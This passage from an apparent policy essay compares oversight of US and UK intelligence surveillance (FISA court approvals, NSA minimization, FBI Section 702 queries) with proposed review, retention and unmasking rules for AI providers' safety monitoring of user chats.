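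That reservation matters because a wrong date and an invented meeting would each count as one issue. FBI and Justice Department officials told the court that many of the errors were typos or similarly minor. In April 2020, the department said there had still been probable cause in two cases where it had told the court about errors and omissions (The Washington Times, 2020). The final audit in 2021 found more than 400 departures from the Woods procedures in the 29 applications (Klehm and Kurup, 2021, *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures*). A wider check of over 7,000 applications found that at least 183, or under 3%, had missing, destroyed or incomplete files (The Washington Times, 2021).

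Most FISA applications are probably not like the ones against Carter Page. But the Woods files were a poor safeguard even when agents kept them properly, because they contain support only for what an application says. The worst problem in the Page case was what the applications left out, and a judge can't notice a missing fact by reading more closely.

### The wrong description of 2011

The program approvals failed in a different way. In April 2011 the government asked the court for its annual renewal of Section 702 collection. On 2 May it sent the court a letter of "clarification" about upstream collection, in which the NSA takes messages from the cables that carry internet traffic rather than from companies such as email providers. The NSA's equipment was taking whole "transactions", which could contain many messages, such as a batch of emails loading together. If one email in the batch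 mentioned a target's address, the NSA got them all. The court had understood that the NSA was picking out individual messages to, from or about a target.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 shows how much a determined judge can find out. Judge John Bates spent five months examining the NSA's surveillance. He sent written questions and follow-ups, met senior officials, and held a hearing. In response, the NSA drew a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million it had collected in six months, and its staff reviewed the sample by hand.

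About a tenth of the sample, 5,081 transactions, were bundles. Ten of those contained at least one message between people who were all in the United States, which Section 702 does not allow the NSA to collect intentionally. Scaled up, with a margin for error, that came to between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. The NSA had not checked the transactions that held a single message. When the court asked about those, the agency gave no estimate but said the rate should be no higher than among the bundles. Bates therefore applied the bundles' rate, about 0.2%, to the 11.9 million single messages collected in six months. The result was about 23,000, so the NSA might be collecting as many as 46,000 more domestic messages a year.

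Upstream collection made up only about 9% of the 250 million internet communications that the NSA gathered annually under Section 702. The NSA had been collecting bundles since before the court first approved the program in 2008, so all the court's earlier approvals had rested on an inaccurate description of the program. Bates wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the Court had been led to believe", and noted that this was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major program in less than three years (one of the others concerned the phone-records program).

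Bates accepted the targeting rules but found that the handling rules, as applied to bundles, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government rewrote the handling rules within the month. The new version cut the time the NSA could keep upstream data from five years to two, restricted the use of messages from bystanders, and barred analysts from searching the data for US persons. The court approved it on 30 November. Collection continued throughout, according to a later opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

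Lawfare, a website on national security law, presented the exchange as a sign that the court's oversight is robust. Bates's opinion partly supports that view, because it shows that he scrutinized the program. But the court had approved the program repeatedly before then, and it learned what it had approved only when the government wrote to it.

### The lack of candor of 2016

The ban on searching upstream data for US persons was one of the main reasons the court approved the revised rules in 2011. On 24 October 2016, two days before the court's deadline to rule on the next set of certifications, the government told it that NSA analysts had been breaking the ban far more often than the government had disclosed. Early results from reviews by the NSA's inspector general and compliance office suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they examined. The government had not mentioned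 this at a hearing on 4 October.

In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the silence to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. The government mainly blamed human error, but the design of some search tools also contributed. They searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Collyer reasonably thought it would have been better to make analysts choose to include it.

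Collyer put off a decision until the end of January. By then the NSA was still working out which of its systems could run the searches, and the government asked for time until 26 May. The court gave it until 28 April. In March the NSA went further and gave up "about" collection, the gathering of messages that mention a target's address but are not to or from the target. That got rid of the worst kinds of bundle. The agency also agreed to delete most of the upstream data it already had, and Collyer approved the narrower program on 26 April.

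The NSA made this decision itself, but the judge's refusal to sign surely influenced it. The delay gave the court bargaining power that it lacks when it approves rules and waits for reports on how they are working. That power was limited. ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* notes that the previous year's certifications stayed in force while the court waited, so the program continued for six months after the government had reported the violations.

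The court relies on the government to report violations, and it did not discover the problem itself in any of the three cases. An inspector general found the errors about Page after a political dispute that few surveillance targets' cases would attract. The government disclosed the bundles in a letter, and the NSA's internal reviewers found the forbidden searches.

### Giving the court an opponent

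Congress tried to fix part of this in 2015, in the same law that ended the phone-records program. It set up a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances whom the judges can call on for advice. The court is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it decides that an appointment would not be appropriate. Collyer appointed nobody for the 2017 decision, and the blog emptywheel criticized her for not explaining why.

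The best evidence on how the panel works is Chin's 2021 study, *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, which is based on interviews with six of the outside lawyers, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. Chin found that the outside lawyers had not substantially slowed intelligence collection, but also that they seemed to have had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties. The sample is small, though it includes nearly everyone in a position to know, and the interviewees could not discuss classified cases freely.

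The applications against Page never reached the panel because they raised no new legal question. They would have looked routine to anyone who didn't know what was missing from them. This suggests that a lawyer who could argue the law but not see the FBI's files would have made little difference. Such a lawyer might have helped more in the upstream case, where an early question about what the equipment picks up could have saved three years.

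Chin wants Congress to create a permanent special advocate, whose office would oppose the government in the court and audit applications after the court had approved them. Congress considered an advocate in 2015 and rejected the idea. One objection is that an advocate would cause delay. Another is that the government's lawyers, who have a special duty to be frank when no one opposes them, might volunteer less information if they faced an opponent, as ordinary litigants do. This second argument is not very strong, because their record of frankness isn't good enough. The audits seem to be the more valuable half of Chin's proposal, since they could have caught the errors about Page.

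In 2024 Congress passed a law that, according to Goitein, restricted the issues the outside lawyers may address and favored former government personnel in choosing them. Goitein thinks both changes weakened an already weak system. But the law also made an outside lawyer the default for the yearly Section 702 review, and it required the court to have a lawyer analyze in writing the weaknesses in each application against a US person. This analysis resembles what Walton said the staff were already doing in 2013.

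### Britain's double lock

In Britain, a government minister alone approved interception for most of the country's history. Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister still decides whether to issue a warrant, but it normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, has approved it. This arrangement is called the double lock. The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim, for both bulk programs and individual targets.

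Under the British arrangement, an elected politician has to answer for the decision, and a judicial commissioner can stop it. But it shares the FISA court's main weakness, because the commissioner also sees only the government's case. Refusals are rare in Britain as well.

The European Court of Human Rights considered the system that came before the double lock in *Big Brother Watch v. UK* (2021), a case that campaign groups and journalists brought after the Snowden leaks. The court held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if there are safeguards at every stage, from first collection to final use, and that these must get stronger as the process moves closer to individual people. A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, though it need not be a court. Someone independent must supervise the operation while it runs, and people must be able to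 have it reviewed afterwards.

The old British system failed on three points. A minister approved the warrants with no independent check, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and nobody had to sign off in advance on search terms tied to a particular person, such as an email address.

The second and third points contain a useful compromise between approving programs and approving cases. The judges accepted that an agency with a huge and changing list of search terms can't submit each one to an outside body. They required the outside body to approve the categories of search terms, and the agency to have an internal process for approving any term that identifies an individual.

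### Who could approve an AI provider's rules

The stages of AI monitoring fit the European court's description quite well, since each step from the scan to the referral affects fewer people and affects them more seriously.

Prior approval of each flag would be impractical, since one scan of a billion users produced about a million flags in the earlier illustrative example. There are far fewer referrals. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 in a quarter comes to two or three a day. The FISA court issued only 278 individual orders in 2025, but each involved far more paperwork, and a small rota of independent reviewers could probably manage a few chat logs a day. It would therefore make sense to require prior approval for each detection program and each referral, with an exception for emergencies.

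Suppose a provider wants to start flagging conversations about attacks on schools and reporting any stated intention to carry one out. The approving body would need the written definition, with examples that fall just inside and just outside it. It would need to know how much of a user's history a reviewer sees after a flag, how long the provider keeps it, and who else receives it. As the events of 2011 showed, it should also insist on a random sample of what the rule flags in practice. A chat rule can have the bundle problem too, because a flag on one sentence may let a reviewer see weeks of conversation, including messages the user pasted in from other people.

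Sampling takes little work in this setting. If the provider ran the rule silently on 50,000 randomly chosen users, about the size of the NSA's sample, and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, there would be around 50 false flags. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in an afternoon and see what sort of people the rule would wrongly flag. The sample would almost certainly contain no would-be attackers, so the provider would learn about the rule's drawbacks but very little about its benefits, which it would have to argue for using past cases.

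The body would then have to decide whether the harm is serious enough, whether the rule is reasonably designed to find it, and whether a narrower rule would work nearly as well. Before deciding, it should hear from someone who opposes the rule. In the intelligence system, a company like Yahoo can sometimes object. When an AI provider is the one asking for approval, nobody will object unless it is someone's job. An advocate for users would need access to the same data as the provider, permission to test the rule, and a budget that the provider can't cut after losing an argument.

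It is harder to say who should sit on the approving body. All the obvious candidates have problems:

- **A court** would be the most independent, but no US statute gives any court this job. There is also a constitutional trap. If a government body starts to approve or require a company's scanning, a defendant could argue that the company had become an agent of the state, bound by the Fourth Amendment. Some people would count that as an advantage.
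- **A regulator** could hire technical staff and demand documents. But then officials would be helping to decide which kinds of talk get people reported to the police, and the Church Committee's findings are a fair warning about how such lists grow.
- **An independent panel** paid for by the industry avoids both difficulties. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks, is a partial precedent. Meta funds it through a trust and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts, though not its advice on policy. The board mostly looks at decisions after Meta has made them.

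A panel looks the most practical of these for now, at least for detection rules. Like the FISA court, it would rely on what the party it oversees tells it, but that party would have less to lose by misleading it. A government lawyer who misleads the FISA court risks professional discipline, and unauthorized electronic surveillance is a crime. Without a new law, a provider that gave its panel a flattering description of a classifier would risk little more than embarrassment.

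When reviewing individual referrals, an AI reviewer would have one advantage over the judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page. Those judges had to rely on the FBI's summary of what its informants had said. The main evidence for a referral is the conversation itself, and the provider has all of it. A reviewer who reads the whole log, and not just the alarming extract, can see when a threat is part of a novel. Reading the whole log doesn't establish facts outside it, such as whether the user owns a gun, but it prevents the kind of omission that did the most damage in the Page case.

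### Live threats

The obvious objection to requiring approval in advance is that it can take too long. If someone tells a chatbot at eleven at night that they are on their way to kill their sister, the provider should not have to wait for a panel to convene before acting.

Surveillance law allows agencies to act first in an emergency and seek approval soon afterwards. In the United States, the Attorney General can approve emergency surveillance of a single target and must then apply to the FISA court within seven days. In Britain, an urgent warrant takes effect at once, and a commissioner has three working days to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. A provider could likewise call the police immediately and send the file to a reviewer the next morning.

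Late review is less useful for a referral than for a wiretap, because an agency can delete a recording but nobody can undo a visit by armed officers to the wrong house. The reviewer can still notice a provider that labels too many referrals as emergencies and make it tighten its rules, but only if the reviewer sees every emergency referral.

Delay is a better objection to prior approval of detection rules. Scammers change their wording in hours, and a provider that had to wait 30 days for permission to update a classifier would always be a month behind them. The approving body could avoid this by approving limits and leaving the daily choices to the staff, as the FISA court does with targets. It might approve a category of misuse, the data that the classifier may read, and the maximum share of harmless users that it may flag. The provider could then retrain the classifier freely and would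 need new approval only to add a category, read more data or raise that maximum.

The risk is the one Bates uncovered, that after enough small changes the system no longer matches the approved description. The panel's staff, not the provider's, could check for this with fairly little effort by drawing a fresh random sample every few months.

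## Limits on keeping, naming and sharing what was collected

The handling rules that Judge Bates rejected in 2011 are called minimization procedures. Under FISA, they must limit how much information about US persons the agencies keep and share, but only as far as the government's need for foreign intelligence allows. Most of the exceptions come from that qualification.

NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) contains the agency's rules, with some passages blacked out. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described the versions it approved in March 2025 as very similar to these.

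### An American's message under the NSA's rules

Suppose the engineer in Ohio answers the missile-parts broker in June 2025, refusing to sell the broker a valve and apologizing for a delay caused by a daughter's surgery. The email company gives this reply to the government with the rest of the broker's mail.

If nobody ever opens the reply, the NSA must normally delete it five years after the yearly certification expires. A certification from March 2025 would run until about March 2026, so the reply could stay in the database until March 2031, almost six years after the engineer wrote it.

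An analyst who opens the reply has to decide whether it is a foreign communication (at least one party is outside the United States), whether it is to or from a target, and whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Analysts must destroy information about a US person once they can see it is clearly irrelevant. The surgery is irrelevant, but the same email mentions the valve, which reveals what the broker is trying to buy. The NSA would probably keep the email, and it can keep foreign intelligence indefinitely.

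The five-year limit has other exceptions. A senior NSA official can extend it in writing for a whole category of messages. The agency can keep a message that appears to be encrypted for as long as it is useful for codebreaking, and the five years begin only once someone has decrypted it. That exception may now be broad, since so many people use encrypted messaging apps. The Justice Department can also have the NSA hold data for a lawsuit, and then generally only people working on the lawsuit can use it.

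The rules are stricter about messages the NSA should not have collected. If the broker had secretly been in Chicago when the engineer wrote, the reply would count as domestic, and the NSA would have to destroy it once it recognized this. The NSA's director could keep it only by deciding so in writing for that particular message, and only on certain grounds, such as significant foreign intelligence or an imminent threat to life.

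If Justice Department lawyers think an analyst had no proper basis for targeting the broker, the NSA has ten business days to start putting the broker's messages on a Master Purge List, which restricts their use, and 90 days to finish. Once the lawyers confirm the mistake, the agency has 30 more days to destroy the messages and to revise or recall reports based on them.

Suppose instead that the targeting was proper and the analyst writes a report about the valve. Replacing the engineer's name with "a U.S. person" is called masking, and it should leave readers with no reasonable way to identify the engineer. The analyst can include the name from the start if the recipient needs it for official duties and the case meets one of several listed conditions, such as that the name is necessary to understand the intelligence or that the engineer may be working for a foreign power.

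Otherwise, an official has to request the name, which is called unmasking. According to ODNI, each request goes through an approval process that leaves a written record.

Masking protects people only in finished reports. The NSA can also give raw messages to the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, each of which has its own minimization rules. If the broker is relevant to an open FBI investigation, the FBI may have the engineer's whole email, including the name and the surgery, before anyone writes a report. The court has blocked some of this sharing. It does not let the NSA share raw messages from upstream internet collection without new rules that the court has reviewed, and the FBI may not use raw data from the drug-trafficking certification in its investigations.

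### Deletion and masking in practice

The duty to destroy messages once analysts recognize them as irrelevant seems to have achieved little. emptywheel's *WaPo and PCLOB Agree NSA Does Not Comply with Its Minimization Procedures* (2014) argued that the NSA was ignoring it. The Washington Post had studied about 160,000 conversations from the Snowden leak and found that the agency kept many that its own analysts had called useless. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported the same month that analysts rarely purged such messages. This isn't very surprising, since a message that looks useless today might matter next year and an analyst who keeps it faces no penalty.

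The evidence for masking is better. In the same leaked files, the Post counted more than 65,000 masked references to Americans and nearly 900 unmasked email addresses that probably belonged to Americans, so the NSA was hiding most identities, at least in those files.

The five-year limit should be more reliable than a rule to destroy messages once someone recognizes them as worthless, because software can delete old messages without anyone having to judge them, provided the software works. In November 2020, a coding error in an FBI update stopped one system from deleting emails and chats that had no attachments. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported that the FBI wrongly kept 72,391,011 items as a result, some from Section 702 and some from surveillance under individual FISA orders. FBI staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted, and information from the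 overdue items went out in 193 disseminations.

The FBI eventually purged all the items except 380 that it still needed for lawsuits or recalling reports. Staff had opened fewer than one in 500, so most of the harm was potential. But a single faulty update had stopped the main limit on retention from working for tens of millions of items.

The NSA had cut its retention of upstream data from five years to two to satisfy Bates, but Lawfare's *Intelligence Surveillance & Privacy* reports that the court later let it return to five. The change was smaller than it sounds, because by then the NSA had stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. The court also learned that the CIA's translation help for the National Counterterrorism Center had produced a log of encrypted text, kept for up to five years, in violation of the center's 2018 rules. It approved the practice under the 2019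 rules as a "narrow exception".

Each change may have been reasonable, but the yearly review gives the government, and not the people whose messages it holds, a regular chance to ask for more latitude. Not every change has favored the government. In 2025 the agencies revised their protections for lawyers' messages after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, and the court insisted on stricter standards for Americans' information in the drug-trafficking program.

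### Why foreigners get less protection

The engineer gets these protections because of their legal status. The NSA's procedures have one sentence on keeping and sharing foreign communications about non-US persons, and it allows both in any form that other law and policy permit. The FISA court does not apply the Fourth Amendment to foreigners abroad, so it has no constitutional reason to demand more protection for them.

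Even the definition of foreign intelligence depends on nationality. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" a threat such as terrorism, while information about a US person must be "necessary" to protect against it. The NSA presumes that a person who is abroad or whose location is unknown is not a US person unless it has reason to think otherwise, so it wrongly treats some Americans as foreigners.

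The 2022 executive order on signals intelligence narrowed the gap between protections for US persons and for everyone else by requiring safeguards for everyone's personal information. According to ODNI, the Oversight Board found in a 2025 review that the agencies had updated their policies to comply. But a president can revoke an executive order, whereas the protections for US persons are in a statute. An AI provider has no obvious reason to copy this distinction, because it has users all over the world and wrongly flagging them does as much harm wherever they live.

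### What language models could do to these limits

The Just Security article *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, argues that language models weaken both the retention limit and masking.

The argument about retention is that the five-year limit worked partly because agencies couldn't read everything they collected, so unread messages expired. A model can read far more messages and write a plausible foreign-intelligence reason for keeping each one. An official may still have to approve the reasons, but nobody can properly check a hundred thousand of them. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, hoping a model will later find connections that a person would miss.

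The NSA's rules are looser than the article suggests. The article describes a senior official's written decision as the way to keep data longer. But the rules let that official extend the limit for an entire category, and a message that contains foreign intelligence doesn't need a senior official's approval. The NSA must "specifically" determine that each such message qualifies, but the rules don't expressly require a person to do this.

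There is no public evidence that an agency has used a language model in this way. If the FISA court has considered the question, its analysis is classified. The closest precedent is a much simpler failure at the FBI, where automatic alerts marked stored items. One alert labeled empty items to help staff organize their work. The deletion software could treat any marked item as one that a person had reviewed, and so keep it longer. Some of the items labeled empty did contain Section 702 information. The FBI couldn't tell how many it had kept too long, because it couldn't distinguish automatic marks from human ones. The court thought the privacy harm was probably small, but the case shows that automatic labels can extend retention without anyone intending it.

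The claim about masking has more direct evidence, though not from intelligence agencies. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested language models on Reddit posts and found that the best one guessed personal details such as location and income correctly up to 85% of the time. Newer models are much more capable. If a report refers to an engineer only as "a U.S. person" but says that the person makes a certain valve and refused to sell it on a certain date, those details might leave only a few candidates, and a model that could also read other reports might identify the engineer.

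Officials have always been able to guess masked names, but a model can do it with little effort across thousands of reports, and an official who gets a name that way never has to file an unmasking request. A wrong guess could be worse than a right one, because an engineer at a different company might come under suspicion with no record of why.

We can still only infer whether agencies will use models this way. They could also use them to enforce the rules, for example by finding irrelevant messages that analysts never delete, or by checking whether a masked report is easy to unmask before it goes out. But agencies now have much stronger reasons to find intelligence than to delete data. Just Security calls on Congress to make them show that retention limits and masking still work when they use models. To test masking, an agency could try to identify the people in a sample of its own reports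 and tell the court how often it succeeded.

The NSA requires a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency shares it, and the government must promptly tell the court if that changes. The court could ask for the same review before the NSA keeps an American's message past the normal retention limit.

AI providers already have both the models and the conversations. Removing the account name from a chat gives limited privacy if the user has mentioned a rare illness, an employer and a small town. A provider could still borrow unmasking from intelligence agencies. The first reviewer would see a flagged chat without the account name and would have to record a reason before revealing the name. The reviewer could then dismiss most false flags without learning who wrote the chat.

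### How long AI providers keep chats

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis reports several retention periods that providers had set as of February 2026. The five-year, two-year and seven-year periods in the table are Anthropic's, and the three-year period is Google's. The other entries come from the companies' consumer terms and public statements from around that time.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
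|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | 30 days in back-end systems, or five years if the user allows training | 18 months by default, which the user can change |
| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | Up to 30 days, unless flagged | Removed, unless a reviewer has read them |
| Flagged chats | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Up to two years | No fixed period given |
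| Safety scores | No fixed period given | Up to seven years | No fixed period given |
| Chats read by reviewers | No separate period given | No separate period given | Up to three years, even after deletion |
| Use for training | Yes by default; users can opt out | Yes by default; users can opt out, but flagged chats may still train safety models | Yes by default; opting out generally stops Gemini from saving chats |
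| Use for advertising | Past chats can shape ads for some US users | No ads | No plans for ads |

The seven-year period is longer than the NSA's normal limit for a message that nobody has reviewed. A safety score contains much less information than a conversation. But after two years the chat may be gone while the score remains, so neither the user nor a new reviewer could check whether the score was fair. In the earlier illustrative example, about a million harmless users would have such a score on file.

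The two-year period also starts when an automated system flags a chat, and Anthropic's terms do not appear to set a shorter period for chats that a reviewer clears. The NSA at least has a duty to destroy an American's irrelevant message once an analyst recognizes it, though analysts rarely destroy such messages.

Users may not expect that their training choices can affect how long their data is kept. An Anthropic user who agrees to training also accepts the five-year retention period, although deleting a chat overrides it. Christakis found that at least two other providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's training opt-out for the whole conversation, without warning. He recommends separate choices for history, retention and training, and separate user controls for safety work and product improvement.

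Ads raise a similar problem. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Personalization is on by default, and if the memory feature is also on, the system uses past chats and stored memories to choose ads. This personalization relies on ordinary chats, and none of the three companies has announced using safety flags for advertising. But some advertisers would value a flag for suicidal talk, for example, so a firm ban on using safety flags for ads would be better than leaving the matter unaddressed.

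The NSA's rules contain a model for such a ban. When the agency uses Section 702 data to check whether someone has broken into its networks, it may keep that data for a year "solely for that limited purpose". A provider could make the same commitment about everything it keeps for safety reasons.

### The New York Times preservation order

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang overrode OpenAI's promise to delete users' chats. She ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, had argued that chats in which ChatGPT reproduced its articles might be disappearing.

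The order covered free and paying ChatGPT users and many businesses that used OpenAI's API. It excluded ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers and businesses with zero-retention agreements, so once again the customers with the strongest contracts had the most protection. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

In October the court ended OpenAI's general duty to keep chats, for those from 26 September onward. OpenAI went back to its usual deletion schedule but still had to keep what it had already saved. In November Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Stein upheld that order too, in January 2026. Users had to rely on the removal of identifying details and on court limits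 on who could read their chats, although chats can reveal a good deal about their authors even without names.

The NSA's exception for lawsuits is written more narrowly than the OpenAI order. The Justice Department must specify in writing what information the agency should keep and for which case, and the FISA court gets a yearly account of these holds. The OpenAI order covered the deleted chats of nearly every consumer user because of a dispute over newspaper articles. No contract exempts a provider from such an order, but a court can't make it preserve data it never stored. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health, in which the provider would delete them quickly and not use them for training or ads. That would have left less to preserve, although a court could still order the provider to stop deleting.

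### Slow and repeated misuse

The main argument against deleting chats quickly is that some misuse is spread over months. A fraudster could build a fake investment site in pieces, asking a model for help every six weeks. A provider that kept chats for only 30 days would never have two of those requests at once. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for business customers rests on the same argument, though it would be too short to catch this fraudster.

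This is a good reason to keep some records, but a weaker reason to keep all of them for years. Many consumers never delete their chats, so the provider often has a long history anyway. A short retention limit mostly affects deleted chats and business traffic. Criminals probably delete more chats than average, but so do people who have written about an illness or an affair. A longer history also makes a detector more likely to mistake harmless messages for an alarming pattern.

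The NSA kept its bulk phone records for five years, and in 2014 the Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The comparison with AI providers is imperfect because the phone records contained no conversations, but it suggests that a provider should have to show what its older data has helped it catch.

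A reasonable compromise would tie retention to what a reviewer finds. The provider could delete unflagged chats soon after the user does, and do the same with flagged chats that a reviewer clears, along with their scores. It could keep confirmed misuse for a year or two to recognize the same person or method again. The provider would still miss a fraudster who deletes every chat and whose individual requests all look innocent. It could catch that person only by keeping everyone's deleted chats.

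## Rules for searching stored communications

The longer an agency or an AI provider keeps messages, the more people it can look up in them later. The NSA collected the Ohio engineer's email because it was interested in the missile-parts broker. An FBI agent who searches the database for the engineer's name months later is using that email for a different purpose, to learn about someone the government could not have targeted under Section 702.

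ODNI calls a query a basic analytic step and correctly points out that it doesn't collect any new data. But nobody in the government learns anything about a person from a collected email until someone opens it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes a search for a US person as a further intrusion on that person's privacy, on top of the original collection.

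### How an FBI query works

Under the court-approved standard, the person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search is likely to find some, and choose terms that avoid pulling in unrelated material. A tip that the broker had been writing to someone at the engineer's company would probably be enough, but a vague suspicion of the engineer would not be. A search on a common surname alone would probably be too broad.

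An FBI agent must first choose to include Section 702 data in a search, because the FBI's systems now leave it out by default. The agent then labels the search term as belonging to a US person, a presumed US person or someone else. If the label is US person or presumed US person, the agent must write down the facts that justify the search and get approval, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The law lets a supervisor or a lawyer approve the search, but the FBI decided in 2024 to leave this to lawyers. It has kept that policy for now, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. The system records the term for the later audit.

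Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year to April 2025, according to the Justice Department OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

### The court's findings in 2018 and 2022

For the first several years of Section 702, Justice Department audits found no significant problems with FBI queries. From about 2016, they found more and more improper ones. Some employees were checking whole groups of people for damaging information without asking whether each person met the standard. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions more than 70,000 queries in March 2017 connected with security checks on people who needed access to FBI buildings. A tool called a batch job made group searches easy by letting an employee run a long list of names with a single justification.

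In October 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's query rules, as the bureau was applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI had run too many unjustified searches, and it did not require its staff to write down why they were searching for an American. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required this. The outside lawyers advising the court proposed requiring agents to write a reason before they could see the results. The judge liked the idea, partly because it would make agents think about the standard for a search while they were making one.

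In 2019 the FBI's systems began hiding the Section 702 results of a search for an American until the agent gave a justification, but the agent could pick one from a drop-down list. In September 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court questioned whether choosing from a list amounted to a written statement of facts, and called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". The FBI replaced the list with a blank box that fall.

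By then the department had found some of the worst searches on record. FBI staff had run batch searches on people arrested during the protests and unrest of summer 2020 and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They had also searched for members of Congress and for people suspected of involvement in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In each case, they lacked specific facts suggesting that searching Section 702 data for these people would turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

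The court reviewed these violations in an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later. EFF (2023), a digital rights group, complained that the court had given the FBI "all-but-endless do-overs" and had praised promising steps each time. The complaint has some merit, because the court had found a constitutional violation in 2018, and the searches for protesters and donors came after the FBI's first attempt to fix it.

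The FBI also ignored a narrower rule, in force from 2018, that required it to get a court order before opening the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The department reported several violations of this rule, but as of September 2021 the FBI had never applied for an order. The FBI had also reported running no crime-only searches for Americans over one three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

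### New defaults and the 2024 law

Some of the improper searches were accidents. The FBI's systems searched several databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user remembered to exclude it. The designers wanted to make sure nobody missed a threat. Judge Collyer had criticized the same design in the NSA's search tools in 2017, but the FBI didn't reverse its own default until the summer of 2021. It also added a reminder for users who left the data out, in case they needed it.

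The FBI tightened approvals at about the same time. From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch job that would produce 100 or more queries. From March 2022, the deputy director and a senior lawyer both had to approve any search for a politician or anyone in certain other sensitive categories. In 2023, the FBI introduced escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence.

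In April 2024, Congress wrote several of these changes, including the default, into law and went further on some. Every search for an American now needs prior approval except in an emergency, and every batch job, whatever its size, needs a lawyer's approval. The law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batch jobs. It also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to life or to meet a legal duty in litigation, such as the duty to give a defendant helpful evidence.

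The error rate seems to have fallen, though not steadily. Reviewers found that about 1.8% of the FBI queries covered in the court's April 2023 opinion fell short of the standard. The rate was 4.2% a year later and 0.9% in March 2025. The 0.9% figure comes from 19,364 queries across 17 reviews of field divisions. In one division, 46 of 396 queries failed (about 11.6%), so an office can still do badly when the average is low.

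The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches for Americans on a wide scale, and that most remaining errors were mistakes such as typos. The OIG declined to say the problem was over because it had relied on the department's own judgments about which searches were improper and had covered only one year under the new law.

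### Counting the searches

The FBI's count of US-person queries has fallen by about 94% since 2022:

| Twelve months to the end of November | US-person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures are counts of search terms. If ten agents look up the same email address, the FBI counts it once. If one agent looks up a person's name, passport number and three email addresses, that counts as five. The FBI has removed duplicates this way only since 2022, so its figures for earlier years aren't comparable. Batch jobs raise the total, because one American on a list of 50 names makes all 50 count as US-person queries.

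ODNI attributes much of the drop in searches to the new controls and to individual caution. Some of that caution may be excessive. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very worried that agents had stopped running searches they should run. A falling count does not distinguish between improper searches that were avoided and useful ones that were never run.

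By contrast, the FBI ran more searches for evidence that it might owe to people in litigation, mostly defendants. It ran 1,081 of these in 2025, which The American Prospect reports was roughly ten times the previous year's figure. Goitein told the magazine that either the FBI had become much more diligent about defendants' rights or it was misusing these searches, and indicated that misuse seemed more likely. ODNI attributes the increase to year-to-year changes in the number of prosecutions and the evidence they require. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

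### Filter tools

The yearly counts cover only searches that the FBI classes as queries. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. The agencies also had tools for narrowing down a set of messages, and they treated some of this narrowing as sorting rather than querying, even though the definition seems broad enough to cover any search.

Suppose an agent searches for the broker. The broker is a foreigner, so the extra rules for Americans don't apply. The FBI's "advanced filter function" could list everyone who had been in touch with a target and how many times each person appeared. The agent could pick the engineer from the list and read the engineer's messages without typing a name, writing a reason or asking a lawyer.

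Justice Department lawyers concluded in February 2025 that picking a person this way ran a new query, with the person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the tool off. The department couldn't check whether the earlier searches had been proper because it didn't have the historical records.

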